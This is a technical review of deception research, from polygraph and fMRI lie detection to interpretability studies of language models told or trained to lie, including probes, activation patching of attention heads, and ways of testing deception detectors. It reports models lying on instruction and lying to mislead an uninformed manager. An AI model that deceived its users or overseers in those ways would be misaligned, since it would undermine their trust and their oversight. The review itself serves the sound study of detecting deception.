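The polygraph grew out of William Marston's work on blood pressure in the 1910s. It records signs of arousal such as heart rate, breathing and sweat, but nervousness can produce these signs in honest people, and practised liars may stay calm. In 2003 the US National Research Council said that scientists were still raising many of the objections Marston's critics had raised in 1917.

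Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, seemed promising because it might detect the mental work of lying itself. In typical early experiments, participants denied holding a playing card they had, or "stole" a ring or a watch and then denied taking either. Researchers compared the lies with truthful answers and attributed any extra activity during the lies to deception.

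By 2014, 23 studies had reported 28 such comparisons. They found activity in much the same areas, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobule and the anterior insula, although no area was active in every study. These areas also support attention, memory and the suppression of habitual responses. Inferring a mental process from an active region, known as reverse inference, is reliable only if other processes seldom activate that region.

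Two experiments suggested that processes other than lying often activate the brain areas associated with it. Hakun and colleagues had people secretly choose a number, then showed them a series of numbers in the scanner. In all three participants, prefrontal and parietal areas responded more strongly to the chosen number, both when they lied about it and when they only watched. Gamer and colleagues had participants memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button for every item they saw. The memorised items activated the same prefrontal and insular areas as lies had in earlier studies, although participants had nothing to lie about.

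High accuracy didn't rule out such explanations. Two analyses of one dataset distinguished individual lies from truths with 78% and 88% accuracy, but truthful answers in that experiment also required a much rarer hand movement than lies did. Kozel and colleagues' method identified every participant who had committed a mock crime and lied about it, but it also flagged 67% of those who had committed none. In a group of 100 honest people and one liar, a test with those error rates would flag 68 people, 67 of them wrongly. Two companies nevertheless began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. US courts refused to admit the results in all three cases where someone offered them between 2010 and 2012.

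In most of these studies, people lied because an experimenter told them to, about matters of little importance to them. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania later carried out the first blinded comparison of fMRI and the polygraph in the same people, as the World Economic Forum (2016) reported, but comparing the two methods' accuracy doesn't show what either one detects. In *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, Feng, Hung and Hsieh (2022) addressed the concern that a lie detector may really be detecting the extra effort that lying usually takes. They balanced the difficulty of lying and truth-telling, and collected instructed and spontaneous lies separately. Instructed lies remain common, for example in a study of brain waves before lies about personal questions, described in PsyPost's *brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie*.

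### Two games with the same payoffs

In both of Lee and colleagues' games, the participant was the sender and saw two ways of dividing money with a receiver. Option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and option B the reverse. The receiver chose an option without seeing the amounts, relying entirely on the sender's message. The researchers told senders that receivers follow the suggestion 78% of the time, and based each sender's bonus on one random trial from each game.

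The games differed only in the messages. With the payoffs above, the choices were:

| Game | Message | Selfish? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | "Option A will earn you more money than B" | yes | yes |
| Deception | "Option B will earn you more money than A" | no | no |
| Control | "I prefer that you choose option A" | yes | no |
| Control | "I prefer that you choose option B" | no | no |

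In the deception game, the last two columns are identical, so analyzing that game alone cannot separate lying from selfishness. The control game adds a message that is selfish but not false. Neither game includes a message that is false but unselfish, such as a lie told for the receiver's benefit. Lee and colleagues treat the control messages as neither true nor false. One could object that a sender who wants the $10 but politely recommends B is misstating a preference, although that would make the generous message the insincere one.

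Participants recommended the selfish option less often when the wording made it a lie (54.6% of trials) than when it did not (61.9%), a statistically significant difference. The correlation between how often participants lied and how selfish they were in the control game was 0.28, which was not significant.

Forty people took part. Lee and colleagues excluded seven who had made the same kind of choice in more than 90% of trials in at least one game, since a predictor needs examples of both. They trained a whole-brain predictor on 32 of the remaining people's choices in the deception game, tested it on the 33rd, and repeated this until they had left out each person once. One version used two average images per person, one for lies and one for truths, and had to say which was which. The other used a separate image for each of a person's 40 trials. The researchers then ran the same predictors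 on the control game, with selfish choices in place of lies:

| Test | Average images, accuracy | Single trials, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths, deception game | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| Selfish against generous choices, control game | 69.7% | 55.4% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. The accuracies correspond to 26 and 23 of the 33 people, and neither drop from the first row to the second was statistically significant. A moderate difference could go undetected in a sample this small, so the predictor may have been somewhat better at detecting lies than selfishness. But its scores were significantly correlated with selfishness in the control game, and it distinguished lies from honest selfish choices no better than chance.

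In psychologists' terms, the predictor lacked discriminant validity, which a measure has when it is unrelated to things it isn't meant to measure.

### Removing the selfish signal

Lee and colleagues then used the control game to correct the predictor, with a method they call dual-goal tuning. Like a linear probe, the predictor is a weighted sum, with a list of weights, b, that has one entry for each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue). The correction has three steps:

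1. Fit b to lies and truths in the deception game, as before.
2. In the control game, calculate how each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices. This gives a second list, c. The dot product b·c shows how far the lie predictor also tracks selfishness.
3. Subtract a multiple of c from b:

b′ = b − k (b·c / c·c) c

If k = 1, b′·c is exactly zero in the training data, so the corrected predictor no longer tracks selfishness there. Because c varies between groups of people, the researchers adjust k until the predictor identifies selfishness no better than chance in people left out of the training data.

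Suppose there are only two voxels, with b = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1). Then b·c = 4 and c·c = 2, so with k = 1 the new weights are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The corrected predictor subtracts the second voxel's activity from the first's. Selfishness raises both equally, so it doesn't change the output, but anything that raises the first more than the second still increases it. Deleting every voxel that responds to selfishness would have removed both voxels.

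Lee and colleagues tried such deletion, relabelling all the control trials as truthful, and using regression to remove the variation that the two games shared. Each method either left most of the selfish signal in place or removed it but lost considerable accuracy. Dual-goal tuning cut the single-trial correlation with selfishness from 0.084 to −0.007, while the AUROC for lies only fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. It was also the only method that could tell lies from honest selfish choices, with an AUROC of 53.3% (P = 0.018). This is some evidence of a signal beyond selfishness, although it is too weak to be useful for judging any individual statement.

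It is less clear what that signal represents. The control game matches the deception game's payoffs, but Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game requires people to consider whether a message is true, and that lying may also take more working memory and inhibition.

They repeated the analysis in small spheres of 33 voxels across the brain. The superior frontal gyrus and anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to deception, still predicted lies after the correction. The left occipital pole, which contains part of the primary visual cortex, no longer did. They suggest that its earlier success came entirely from shared signals such as selfishness. That conclusion is a little strong, since a weak signal could remain in the region without reaching significance in 33 people.

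### A matched control for a language model

The most direct equivalent would be to give a language model both games. The prompt would list the payoffs, and the model would reply with the letter of the option it recommends, so a lie and an honest selfish choice could end in the same token. The experimenter would vary which letter is the selfish one, train a probe on lies and truths at each layer, and test it on the control game. If a layer's probe did equally well on the control game, its accuracy would not be evidence of a signal specific to lying. Dual-goal tuning could then show whether any such signal remained at that layer. The model would have to make both kinds of choice often enough, which was a problem with seven of the 40 people.

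No published study appears to have done this, but several from 2026 used parts of the design. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar sender-receiver game while steering it towards manipulative and callous traits. Steering raised its average score for antisocial choices in short stories from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale, but its messages in the game never changed. They suggest that exploitation and deception may rely on separate pathways. But a prompt assigning a Machiavellian persona raised the story score to 4.83 and didn't change the messages either. The game had only six scenarios and may have been unable to detect any change.

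Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, held the persona constant. They had copies of Gemma 3 12B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Random noise reversed 10% of the moves. Among rounds in which a deceptive player had promised to cooperate, they compared planned betrayals with promises the player meant to keep but noise broke. A probe at layer 32 of 48 separated the two perfectly, although noise broke only 25 such promises among 1,261 rounds. But the model was about to output "defect" in one group and "cooperate" in the other, so the probe could have been detecting the upcoming move. A closer match would compare defections after a promise to cooperate with openly announced defections.

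Another approach is to test probes on falsehoods told without deceit. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on sarcasm, on games that ask for wrong answers only, and on deceptive lines that the model merely recites or translates. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Jayabahu removed the falsehoods as well, by inserting replies that make no claim, true or false. Probes could still distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones.

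As a control, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) subtracts the median score on ordinary chat requests from each probe's scores. This gives the scores a common zero but doesn't change how a probe ranks lies against honest answers, so it cannot remove a confound.

Von Klinski and colleagues found that existing detectors do much worse when true and false answers share a prompt. Under a prompt that told Llama 3.3 70B to play a character such as a flat-earther, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.44, and one that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant answering truthfully. It scored 0.98 under the shared prompt. Dual-goal tuning has the same aim, but it corrects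 the weights afterwards instead of changing the training data. The new probe is better at detecting falsehood, but not necessarily deceit, because the model is playing a part.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the model produce both honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt. They add a hint towards a wrong answer, sample up to 16 replies, and keep the questions that yield both kinds. This is useful for testing detectors, but it can't show where a lie begins before the reply starts, because two runs on the same prompt are identical until their sampled tokens differ. Shkolnikov (2026) argues more generally, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, that a difference that first arises in sampling isn't evidence of different hidden choices beforehand.

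Shkolnikov's own experiment comes closest to isolating deceit. A model plays a trader that has acted on inside information, and a manager called Amy asks whether it had any. In one version Amy knows nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she has already read the tip. The false answer is the same in both, and the payoff is neutral, but only an uninformed Amy can be misled. Shkolnikov measured the model's preference for the false answer from its scores before sampling. This preference was 33 percentage points higher with an uninformed Amy in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. The differences were 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

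Shkolnikov did not compare the two versions layer by layer. That comparison would need several wordings of the sentence about Amy, and runs that end in the same false answer, so that neither the wording nor the answer could explain a difference between the versions.

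## Llama 2 told to lie: probes that reverse and 46 attention heads

Research on where lying happens inside a language model largely began in 2023, when Campbell and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-70b-chat and copied activity between its honest and lying runs. They traced the model's instructed lies to five neighbouring layers out of 80, then to 46 of its 5,120 attention heads. Copying the outputs of those heads from an honest run into a lying run usually made the model answer truthfully. But the honest run had answered the same question, so the copied activity may have contained the right answer rather than something that makes the model honest.

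### Making the model lie reliably

Each prompt had three parts: a system prompt, a question such as "Is the following statement true or false?", and the opening words of the model's reply, "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The honest runs used Llama 2's standard system prompt, a long paragraph about being helpful, safe and honest. The main lying prompt described the model as "incorrect, lying, and deceitful" and told it to give the opposite of the correct answer even if it secretly knew better.

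On the scientific facts in the filtered set, the model was right 96.2% of the time under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the lying prompt. The best lying prompts often brought accuracy below 5% for both true and false statements. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

The honest and lying prompts differ in length, tone and subject as well as in what they ask for. Two of the other system prompts make a cleaner pair because they differ only in asking for answers "in a truthful manner" or "in a lying manner". However, Campbell and colleagues used the standard prompt as the honest prompt for every patching result they tabulate.

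### Probes on single heads

Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token to tell true statements from false ones. They trained one set of probes on honest runs and another on lying runs, then tested each set on both. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes were up to 90% accurate on the kind of run they weren't trained on, and the two sets had very similar weights. From about layer 23, many probes were right only about 10% of the time on the other kind of run, and the two sets of weights pointed in nearly opposite directions.

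Accuracy this far below 50% means that true and false statements had swapped sides of the probes' thresholds, not just that the new prompt had pushed them all to one side. The researchers suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23. The calculation with three directions showed that a growing answer signal would produce the same reversal without any negated estimate.

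They also measured how much each layer's attention output directly favours the correct word over the incorrect one in the final scores. Layers before 40 contribute almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contribute most of the effect. The probes at layer 23 are therefore unlikely to be reading the word "False" in its final form. The model could still have computed its answer by then and converted it into a word later, which this measure wouldn't detect. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Long and colleagues predicted the coming answer best at around layer 14 of 32, whether the prompt was truthful, neutral or deceptive. But if the model follows its instructions, a probe within any one of those conditions can predict the answer by detecting whether the statement is true.

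A third method, concept erasure, removes from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to tell true statements from false ones. Erasing this information from five layers at a time, over the last 15 tokens, affected accuracy most at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. In the workshop version of the paper, Campbell and colleagues count this as independent evidence for their five layers. It is evidence that the layers matter, but it doesn't show whether they hold the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give. A model that lies whenever it is told to always answers the opposite of the truth, so erasing information about the truth also erases information about the answer.

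### From five layers to 46 heads

Campbell and colleagues patched lying runs by copying in attention-head outputs from an honest run on the same statement. They first patched five consecutive layers at a time, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. When they patched fewer layers at once, layer 19 stood out.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find the important ones, the researchers patched them on 50 scientific facts, leaving out a different head each time. Most omissions made no difference, but 46 lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46 heads raised accuracy on the full set of facts to 83%, compared with 64% for all 320. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads work against the honest answer, or that patching so many adds noise.

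The exact number of heads shouldn't be taken too seriously. With 50 statements, a head could qualify by changing a single answer, and a head whose work another head duplicates might not qualify at all. The published percentages also fit a set of 159 facts, so the 50 used to choose the heads would make up nearly a third of the statements behind the 83%. The other five topics provide a fairer test. The table gives the model's accuracy under the main pair of prompts:

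| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, patched from honest | Honest, patched from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

A patch that only damaged the model would bring its accuracy to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Such damage can't explain the honest model's fall to 9.3% on companies, but it could explain the fall to 48.2% on cities. On inventions and elements, the patched liar still gives more wrong answers than right ones. The patch closes 86% of the gap between lying and honest accuracy for facts, 62% for elements and only 33% for inventions. The patched liar's low accuracy on elements is partly because even the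 honest model does poorly on them under this wording. With a shorter lying prompt and a reply beginning "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions", the patch raised the liar's accuracy on elements from 19.4% to 91.4%, about as high as the honest model's.

Patching is less reliable in the reverse direction, from the lying run into the honest one. When the prompt asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", copying honest activity into the lying run raised accuracy on statements about companies from 2.3% to 97.7%. Copying lying activity into the honest run lowered it only from 98.4% to 95.3%. This may be because the researchers chose heads that make a lying model truthful, and making an honest model lie may require other heads.

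The patch also depends heavily on which tokens it covers. On scientific facts, it had these effects:

| Positions patched | Lying model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last token only | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

The probes reversed at the last token, but patching the 46 heads there changes almost nothing. The two methods point to the same layers but different positions. The reply's opening words take up about a dozen tokens, so the last 15 positions reach back roughly to the start of the reply, and the last 25 probably include part of the statement. By layer 23, these earlier tokens already contain information that helps decide the answer. If only the last token is patched, attention heads in later layers can still read the lying run's version of this information from the earlier tokens.

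### An honest disposition or a finished answer

The donor run supplies the activity, and the recipient run receives it. Suppose the recipient was told to lie about "Tokyo is in Japan" and would answer "False". The donor was told to be honest about the same statement and answers "True". After patching, the recipient also answers "True". The patch may have carried something like the honest instruction, which the model then applied to its stored information about Tokyo, or it may have carried the answer "True".

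The copied activations must have carried more than a record that the statement is true, which later layers would then negate to produce the lie. That record would be the same in the honest and lying runs, so copying it would leave the lie in place.

Donor runs on a different question can distinguish between the two remaining explanations. In every row below, the recipient is the lying run about Japan, which answers "False" if the patch has no effect.

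| Donor | Donor's answer | If the patch carries the answer | If it carries the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan, honest | "True" | "True" | "True" |
| Tokyo is in Peru, honest | "False" | "False" | "True" |
| Tokyo is in Peru, lying | "True" | "True" | "False" |
| Paris is in France, honest | "True" | "True" | "True" |

The predictions are the same for the original experiment, in the first row, but differ for an honest donor about Peru. If the patch carries the honest instruction, the model should say that Tokyo is in Japan, but if it carries the donor's answer, the model should keep lying. The model would also keep lying if the patch failed because the statements didn't match. The lying donor about Peru addresses this, because if the patch carries answers, copying activity from one lie into another should make the model tell the truth, with no honest run involved. The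 donor about Paris checks whether a patch can work at all when the subject changes.

On the scientific facts, where the matched patch reached 83% accuracy, honest donors with the opposite truth value should give about 83% if the heads carry the instruction and about 4% if they carry the answer. Lying donors with the opposite truth value should give the reverse. Intermediate scores could mean that some of the 46 heads carry the instruction and others the answer.

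The choice of positions matters here too, because a patch over the last 25 tokens could overwrite "Japan" with "Peru". The model might then answer the donor's question honestly with "False", the same reply it would give if it had received a finished answer. Patching only the tokens after the statement reduces this risk. The last 15 positions probably include little or none of the statement, and patching them was still enough for 70% accuracy in the original experiment. Those tokens could still hold a summary of the donor's statement, so a reply of "True" after a patch from the honest donor about Peru would be easier to interpret than "False".

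Campbell and colleagues report no test with mismatched donors. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran one on a task unrelated to lying. A model sees patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first or the second, and must complete a new pattern. Wessel copied activity from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. The mismatched donor followed the same rule but used entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching one group of heads worked equally well with matched and mismatched donors, giving 83% accuracy for the first rule in both cases. These heads must carry the rule, because the mismatched donor never contained the right word. The mismatched donor had only about two-thirds of the matched donor's effect in Gemma 2 2B and about half in Qwen 3 4B, so in those models the same heads seem to carry something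 about the particular words too. Lying could involve a similar mixture.

Averaging over many donors is another way to remove the answer. The average of honest runs on equal numbers of true and false statements favours neither answer but keeps what the runs have in common, including the instruction. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models examples of a task and found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of it, which can make a model perform the task in unrelated contexts. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends this procedure to other kinds of prompt. It could be applied to an instruction to lie.

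### Swapped labels and inaccurate answers

The lying prompt that only tells the model to swap the labels "True" and "False" seems like a useful control. Patching the 46 heads should have little effect under this prompt if they deal specifically with lying, but should restore the ordinary labels as easily as it does for a lie if they carry the answer.

But the model barely followed this prompt. Before any patching, it still gave the ordinary label for 81% to 91% of the scientific facts, depending on how the reply began. Patching raised these figures to between 92% and 99%, about as high as under the honest prompt. This result fits both explanations because the model had swapped so few labels to begin with. Patching had more room to improve accuracy on inventions, where it rose from 45.7% to 70.9% under one version of the prompt. However, the starting accuracy was so close to 50% that it suggests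 the model was labeling almost at random rather than swapping labels.

A more useful comparison comes from three other prompts, which ask for answers in an "inaccurate", "deceptive" or "lying" manner and are otherwise almost identical. The model obeyed all three. The appendix results, with the same opening to the reply as in the main experiment, are:

| Manner requested | Facts, before and after patching | Companies, before and after patching |
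|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 2.5% to 44.0% | 3.1% to 29.5% |
| Deceptive | 8.2% to 88.7% | 2.3% to 97.7% |
| Lying | 2.5% to 88.1% | 0.8% to 88.4% |

The patch was weakest for "inaccurate" on all six topics and with all three openings tested. This counts against the simplest version of the finished-answer explanation. The donors and the wrong answers to be corrected were the same, so if the heads just supplied an answer for the rest of the model to repeat, the wording should have mattered little. The heads seem to be more involved when the prompt mentions lying or deceit. However, the researchers chose them using a prompt full of such words, and a search using "inaccurate" might have found different heads that do the same job.

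Glover objects in *Caught and Corrected* that comparing runs where a model is told to lie with honest runs may capture compliance with the word "lie" rather than deception itself. The comparison of the three prompts bears on this objection, because the model's answers are equally false under all three, yet the patch is much less effective when the prompt doesn't mention deceit.

### Repetitions and qualifications

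Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, again found the late reversal in Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models from different developers. They gave Llama 156 differently worded lying prompts. The truth directions of the honest and lying runs began to separate at about layer 9 of 32 and ended up nearly opposite.

They then found the same pattern in a task without any lying. Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. In the later layers, the direction that separates left from right turns away from the one the model uses for Alice's point of view. The model follows these instructions well, so the task works as a control for the probe result, whereas the swapped-label prompt failed as a control for the patching. A late reversal occurs when a task requires the opposite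 answer, whether or not that answer is a lie.

Yang and colleagues' patching experiment also comes close to using a donor without an answer, because it replaced the outputs of heads in an honest run with average outputs from lying runs. The averages covered 20 lying prompts, with up to 100 statements for each. A handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, accounted for most of the effect, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost none. These layers are nearly halfway through the network, whereas the important layers in Llama 2 were about a quarter of the way through.

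If each average covers true and false statements equally, it can't contain the answer to any one of them, so the heads must be passing on something common to all the lying runs. The paper doesn't specify exactly which runs go into each average. It measures behaviour by the change in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words, but that gap would also shrink if the patch merely erased the answer. However, patching the top heads also made the truth direction rotate in later layers, as it does in a lying run. Erasure alone wouldn't obviously cause that rotation, so this is some evidence for a transferable instruction to lie.

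In the game with an ally and a rival, Jayabahu patched activations from honest runs into lying ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the residual stream midway through the network from an ally trial into a rival trial reversed the answer on 99% to 100% of trials if the model had learned to deceive through reward, but on only 51% to 61% if it was following an instruction to deceive. The instructed model also lied less reliably, which may explain part of the gap. In other models, where trained and instructed versions both lied every time, patching reversed at least 95% of answers for both. The size of a patching effect therefore depends partly on how consistently the model lies without the patch.

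Other studies support parts of the original result. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses true and false statements from the same source as Campbell's and adds a prompt telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on other kinds of truth perform poorly on these statements, although a probe trained on all the kinds does well. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switches off heads one at a time in two smaller models and also finds very few that matter for lying. The blog series *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms* describes three stages of lying that recur across model families.

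Attention heads that matter for lying may not be specific to it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked the heads of seven models by how much their outputs change when the prompt orders a lie. It then ranked them by how much their outputs change when a user states a wrong opinion, which models often agree with, rather than a right one. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. In Llama 3.3 70B, the rankings shared 26 of their top 72 heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

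Some of this overlap may come from heads that respond strongly to almost any change in the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the two lists shared 5.5 times as many heads as expected by chance, but Pandey found overlaps of four to seven times chance even with unrelated contrasts such as sentiment and topic.

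## Three stages of lying in twenty chat models

Campbell and colleagues found the late reversal in one large model. Yang, Sun and Buzsáki (2024), in *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, looked for it in 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and described lying as three successive changes across the layers. First the honest and lying runs separate, then true and false statements separate, and finally the truth direction in the lying runs turns until it points opposite to the one in the honest runs. In small models the two directions stayed parallel, and the small model they give as an example kept telling the truth when told to lie.

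The neuroscientists Wannan Yang and György Buzsáki presented the work with Chen Sun at NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* workshop in December 2024. Yang had already published a fuller account in a blog series, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* (2024). The first post covers 15 models and the paper covers 20, so the group presumably added some before the workshop. The post mentions four model families in one place and five in another, but it names only Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi, the same four as the paper.

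### Honest, lying and joking replies

One prompt tells the model to answer "in an honest manner" and the other "in a lying manner". Runs on the same statement therefore differ by little more than one word, so the comparison is cleaner than with the main pair of prompts in the Llama-2-70b experiment. The statements are scientific facts, and the group kept those that the model under test answered correctly with a probability above 0.85. Campbell and colleagues had instead applied this threshold to a smaller, related model.

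They scored each reply as matching the truth, stating its opposite, or doing neither. Llama-2-7b-chat's replies often fell into the last group because they opened with something like "\*wink wink\*" before "true" or "false". Larger models answered straight away, sometimes with absurd claims. Llama-3-70b replied that the Earth was 372 years old and that time-travelling aliens had made it to store their disco records. In two of the four Llama-2-70b-chat replies in Yang's post, the model states the falsehood, labels it as sarcasm and then gives the correct answer.

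Nobody would be fooled by these replies, which supports the objection by Smith and colleagues that a model lying on command may only be playing a role. Some of the difference between honest and lying runs could also come from the difference between a serious and a comic tone. A prompt asking for true answers in a joking tone would have shown how much.

### The stages in Llama-2-7b-chat

The group recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt, and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each run by its position along the first two directions reduces 4,096 numbers to two. PCA has an advantage over probes because it doesn't use the labels, so if the honest and lying runs form two clumps, a fitted boundary didn't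 create them.

The group then quantified each change. The last column of the table shows the results of the earlier calculation using the truth, answer and instruction directions.

| Change | Measure | Layers (of 32) | Signals that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and lying runs separate | Average distance between the two runs of each statement | 8–9 | Instruction and answer |
| True and false statements separate | Distance between their averages (centroids) | 13–14 | Truth and answer |
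| Truth directions turn against each other | Cosine between the honest and lying directions | 13–19 | Truth relative to answer |

The distance between paired runs jumps at about layer 8. True and false statements are still mixed at that depth, so the model has probably not prepared an answer, and the jump most likely reflects the instruction. Without a second honest prompt for comparison, it is unclear how much of the jump comes from wording alone.

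True and false statements form separate clusters in the plot from about layer 13. A probe might well detect the difference earlier, because the plot shows only the largest sources of variation.

The centroids of true and false statements are further apart in honest runs than in lying runs. Yang's post suggests that the measure is at fault, since the clusters look about equally distinct in the plot. Another possible reason is that the truth and answer directions overlap, so the two signals would partly add up in an honest run and partly cancel in a lying one. For example, if the truth signal had strength 2, the answer signal had strength 3 and the cosine between their directions was 0.3, the centroids would be 8.1 apart in honest runs and 6.1 apart in lying runs.

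At layer 13, false statements sit on the same side of the plot in honest and lying runs. By about layer 19 they sit on opposite sides, and the cosine between the honest and lying truth directions has gone from positive to negative. The post calls this a rotation but adds that the word may not be the most accurate, since these layers might instead move the lying runs into a different part of the space.

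The turn happens roughly 40% to 60% of the way through the network, later than the five important layers in Llama-2-70b but close to the depth of the most important heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What two dimensions can hide

A two-dimensional PCA plot can make a gradual change look like a complete flip. In the later layer of the earlier worked example, the four cases spread by 3 along the answer direction, 3 along the instruction direction and 1 along the truth direction. PCA would keep answer and instruction, which account for 18/19 of the squared spread, and drop truth. In the plot, true and false statements would swap sides completely between honest and lying runs, giving a cosine of −1. In the full space, the truth signal remains, perpendicular to the plot, and the cosine is −0.8.

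In the earlier layer of the example, the strengths are 2 for truth, 1 for the answer and 3 for the instruction. PCA would now drop the answer, so the plotted cosine would be 1 instead of 0.6. Someone comparing the two plots would see the truth direction go from perfectly aligned to perfectly opposed, when the cosine actually changes from 0.6 to −0.8.

The group measured the distances between paired runs in both the full space and the projection, which avoids this problem for the first change. The cosine avoids it only if the centroids were also computed in the full space.

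PCA also chooses new axes at every layer, and the sign of each axis is arbitrary. Positions within one plot are comparable, but comparing plots from different layers can't show whether the lying runs, the honest runs, or both turned.

### Inverted truth or a coming answer

Yang's post concludes that a model told to lie first works out the correct answer and then inverts it. The order of the changes supports the claim that the model works out the correct answer first. At layer 13, true and false statements are already separate, and they differ in the same direction whether or not the prompt asks for a lie.

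In these experiments, the runs separate by instruction about five layers before they separate by truth. A commenter on the forum post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* took the study to show that a model evaluates the truth separately from deciding whether to lie, but the prompt determines whether the model lies here.

The inversion is harder to establish. As the calculation with three directions showed, the cosine falls from near 1 to near −1 if an answer signal outgrows a truth signal that never changes. A simpler account of the third stage is that the later layers prepare the answer.

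The group's measurements could test whether the original truth signal survives. The vector from false to true statements contains a truth part and an answer part. The answer part has opposite signs in honest and lying runs, so adding the vectors from the two runs cancels it and leaves the truth part. The sum should shrink towards zero over the layers if the lying model flips its record of the truth, but stay about the same length if the model keeps that record and adds an answer. Noise would keep the sum from reaching exactly zero, so the experimenter would need to compare it with the sum for randomly labelled statements.

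A surviving truth signal would rule out the idea that the model has only one representation of the truth and inverts it. But it wouldn't show what the new signal represents, which might be the word "False" or a separate judgment that the statement is false.

Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals provides indirect evidence that the record of the truth survives. In one version, the prompt doesn't state the secret bit, and the model has to work it out by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials was at chance up to layer 16, but in later layers it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials. When the experiment was repeated, a probe fitted only on ally trials fell to 0.374 by layer 40. The model lied on only 55% of rival trials in that repeat, so the reversal was weaker than in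 Jayabahu's main experiment. Still, the truth remained readable in layers where the ally-only probe had begun to rank trials backwards.

Reversals also occur when a model isn't lying. Yang, Chan and colleagues found one when a model had to describe a scene from the opposite point of view. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a direction meant to track whether answers are correct pointed the wrong way at layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to surface properties of the answers, which that layer still encodes.

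Changing the prompt doesn't usually have such a large effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions for statements with and without added context. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in the early layers and become more alike in the middle layers, after which the angle stays roughly constant on most datasets. Extra context alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal in lying runs, and the obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation is that the answer is reversed.

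One result from Llama-2-7b-chat counts against the narrowest version of this account, in which the late layers simply hold the next token. The model often began its lies with neither "true" nor "false", yet its truth directions still became opposed. It may have prepared the answer a few tokens ahead. The way it began a lie may also have depended on whether the statement was true. The post prints three of this model's lies. The two about false statements begin with "true!" and the one about a true statement begins with an ellipsis.

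### Small models that kept telling the truth

Qwen-1.8B-chat never lied under the lying prompt, and its honest and lying truth directions stayed almost parallel up to the last layer. Qwen-14B-chat lied most of the time, and its directions diverged but did not become opposed. Llama-3-70b, Yi-1.5-34b and Gemma-2-27b all lied and ended with opposed directions. Yang's post proposes using the cosine between the two directions at the final layer to predict whether a model is capable of lying, without reading its output.

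At that layer the prediction is nearly circular, because the model converts the final activity directly into scores for the next token. Suppose the truth signal has strength 1 and the answer signal strength 3, and that the model lies equally often about true and false statements. The answer part of the lying vector then shrinks as the model obeys less often, and disappears when it lies half the time. The expected cosines are:

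| Share of lying runs that end in a lie | Cosine at the final layer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 75% | −0.61 |
| 100% | −0.80 |

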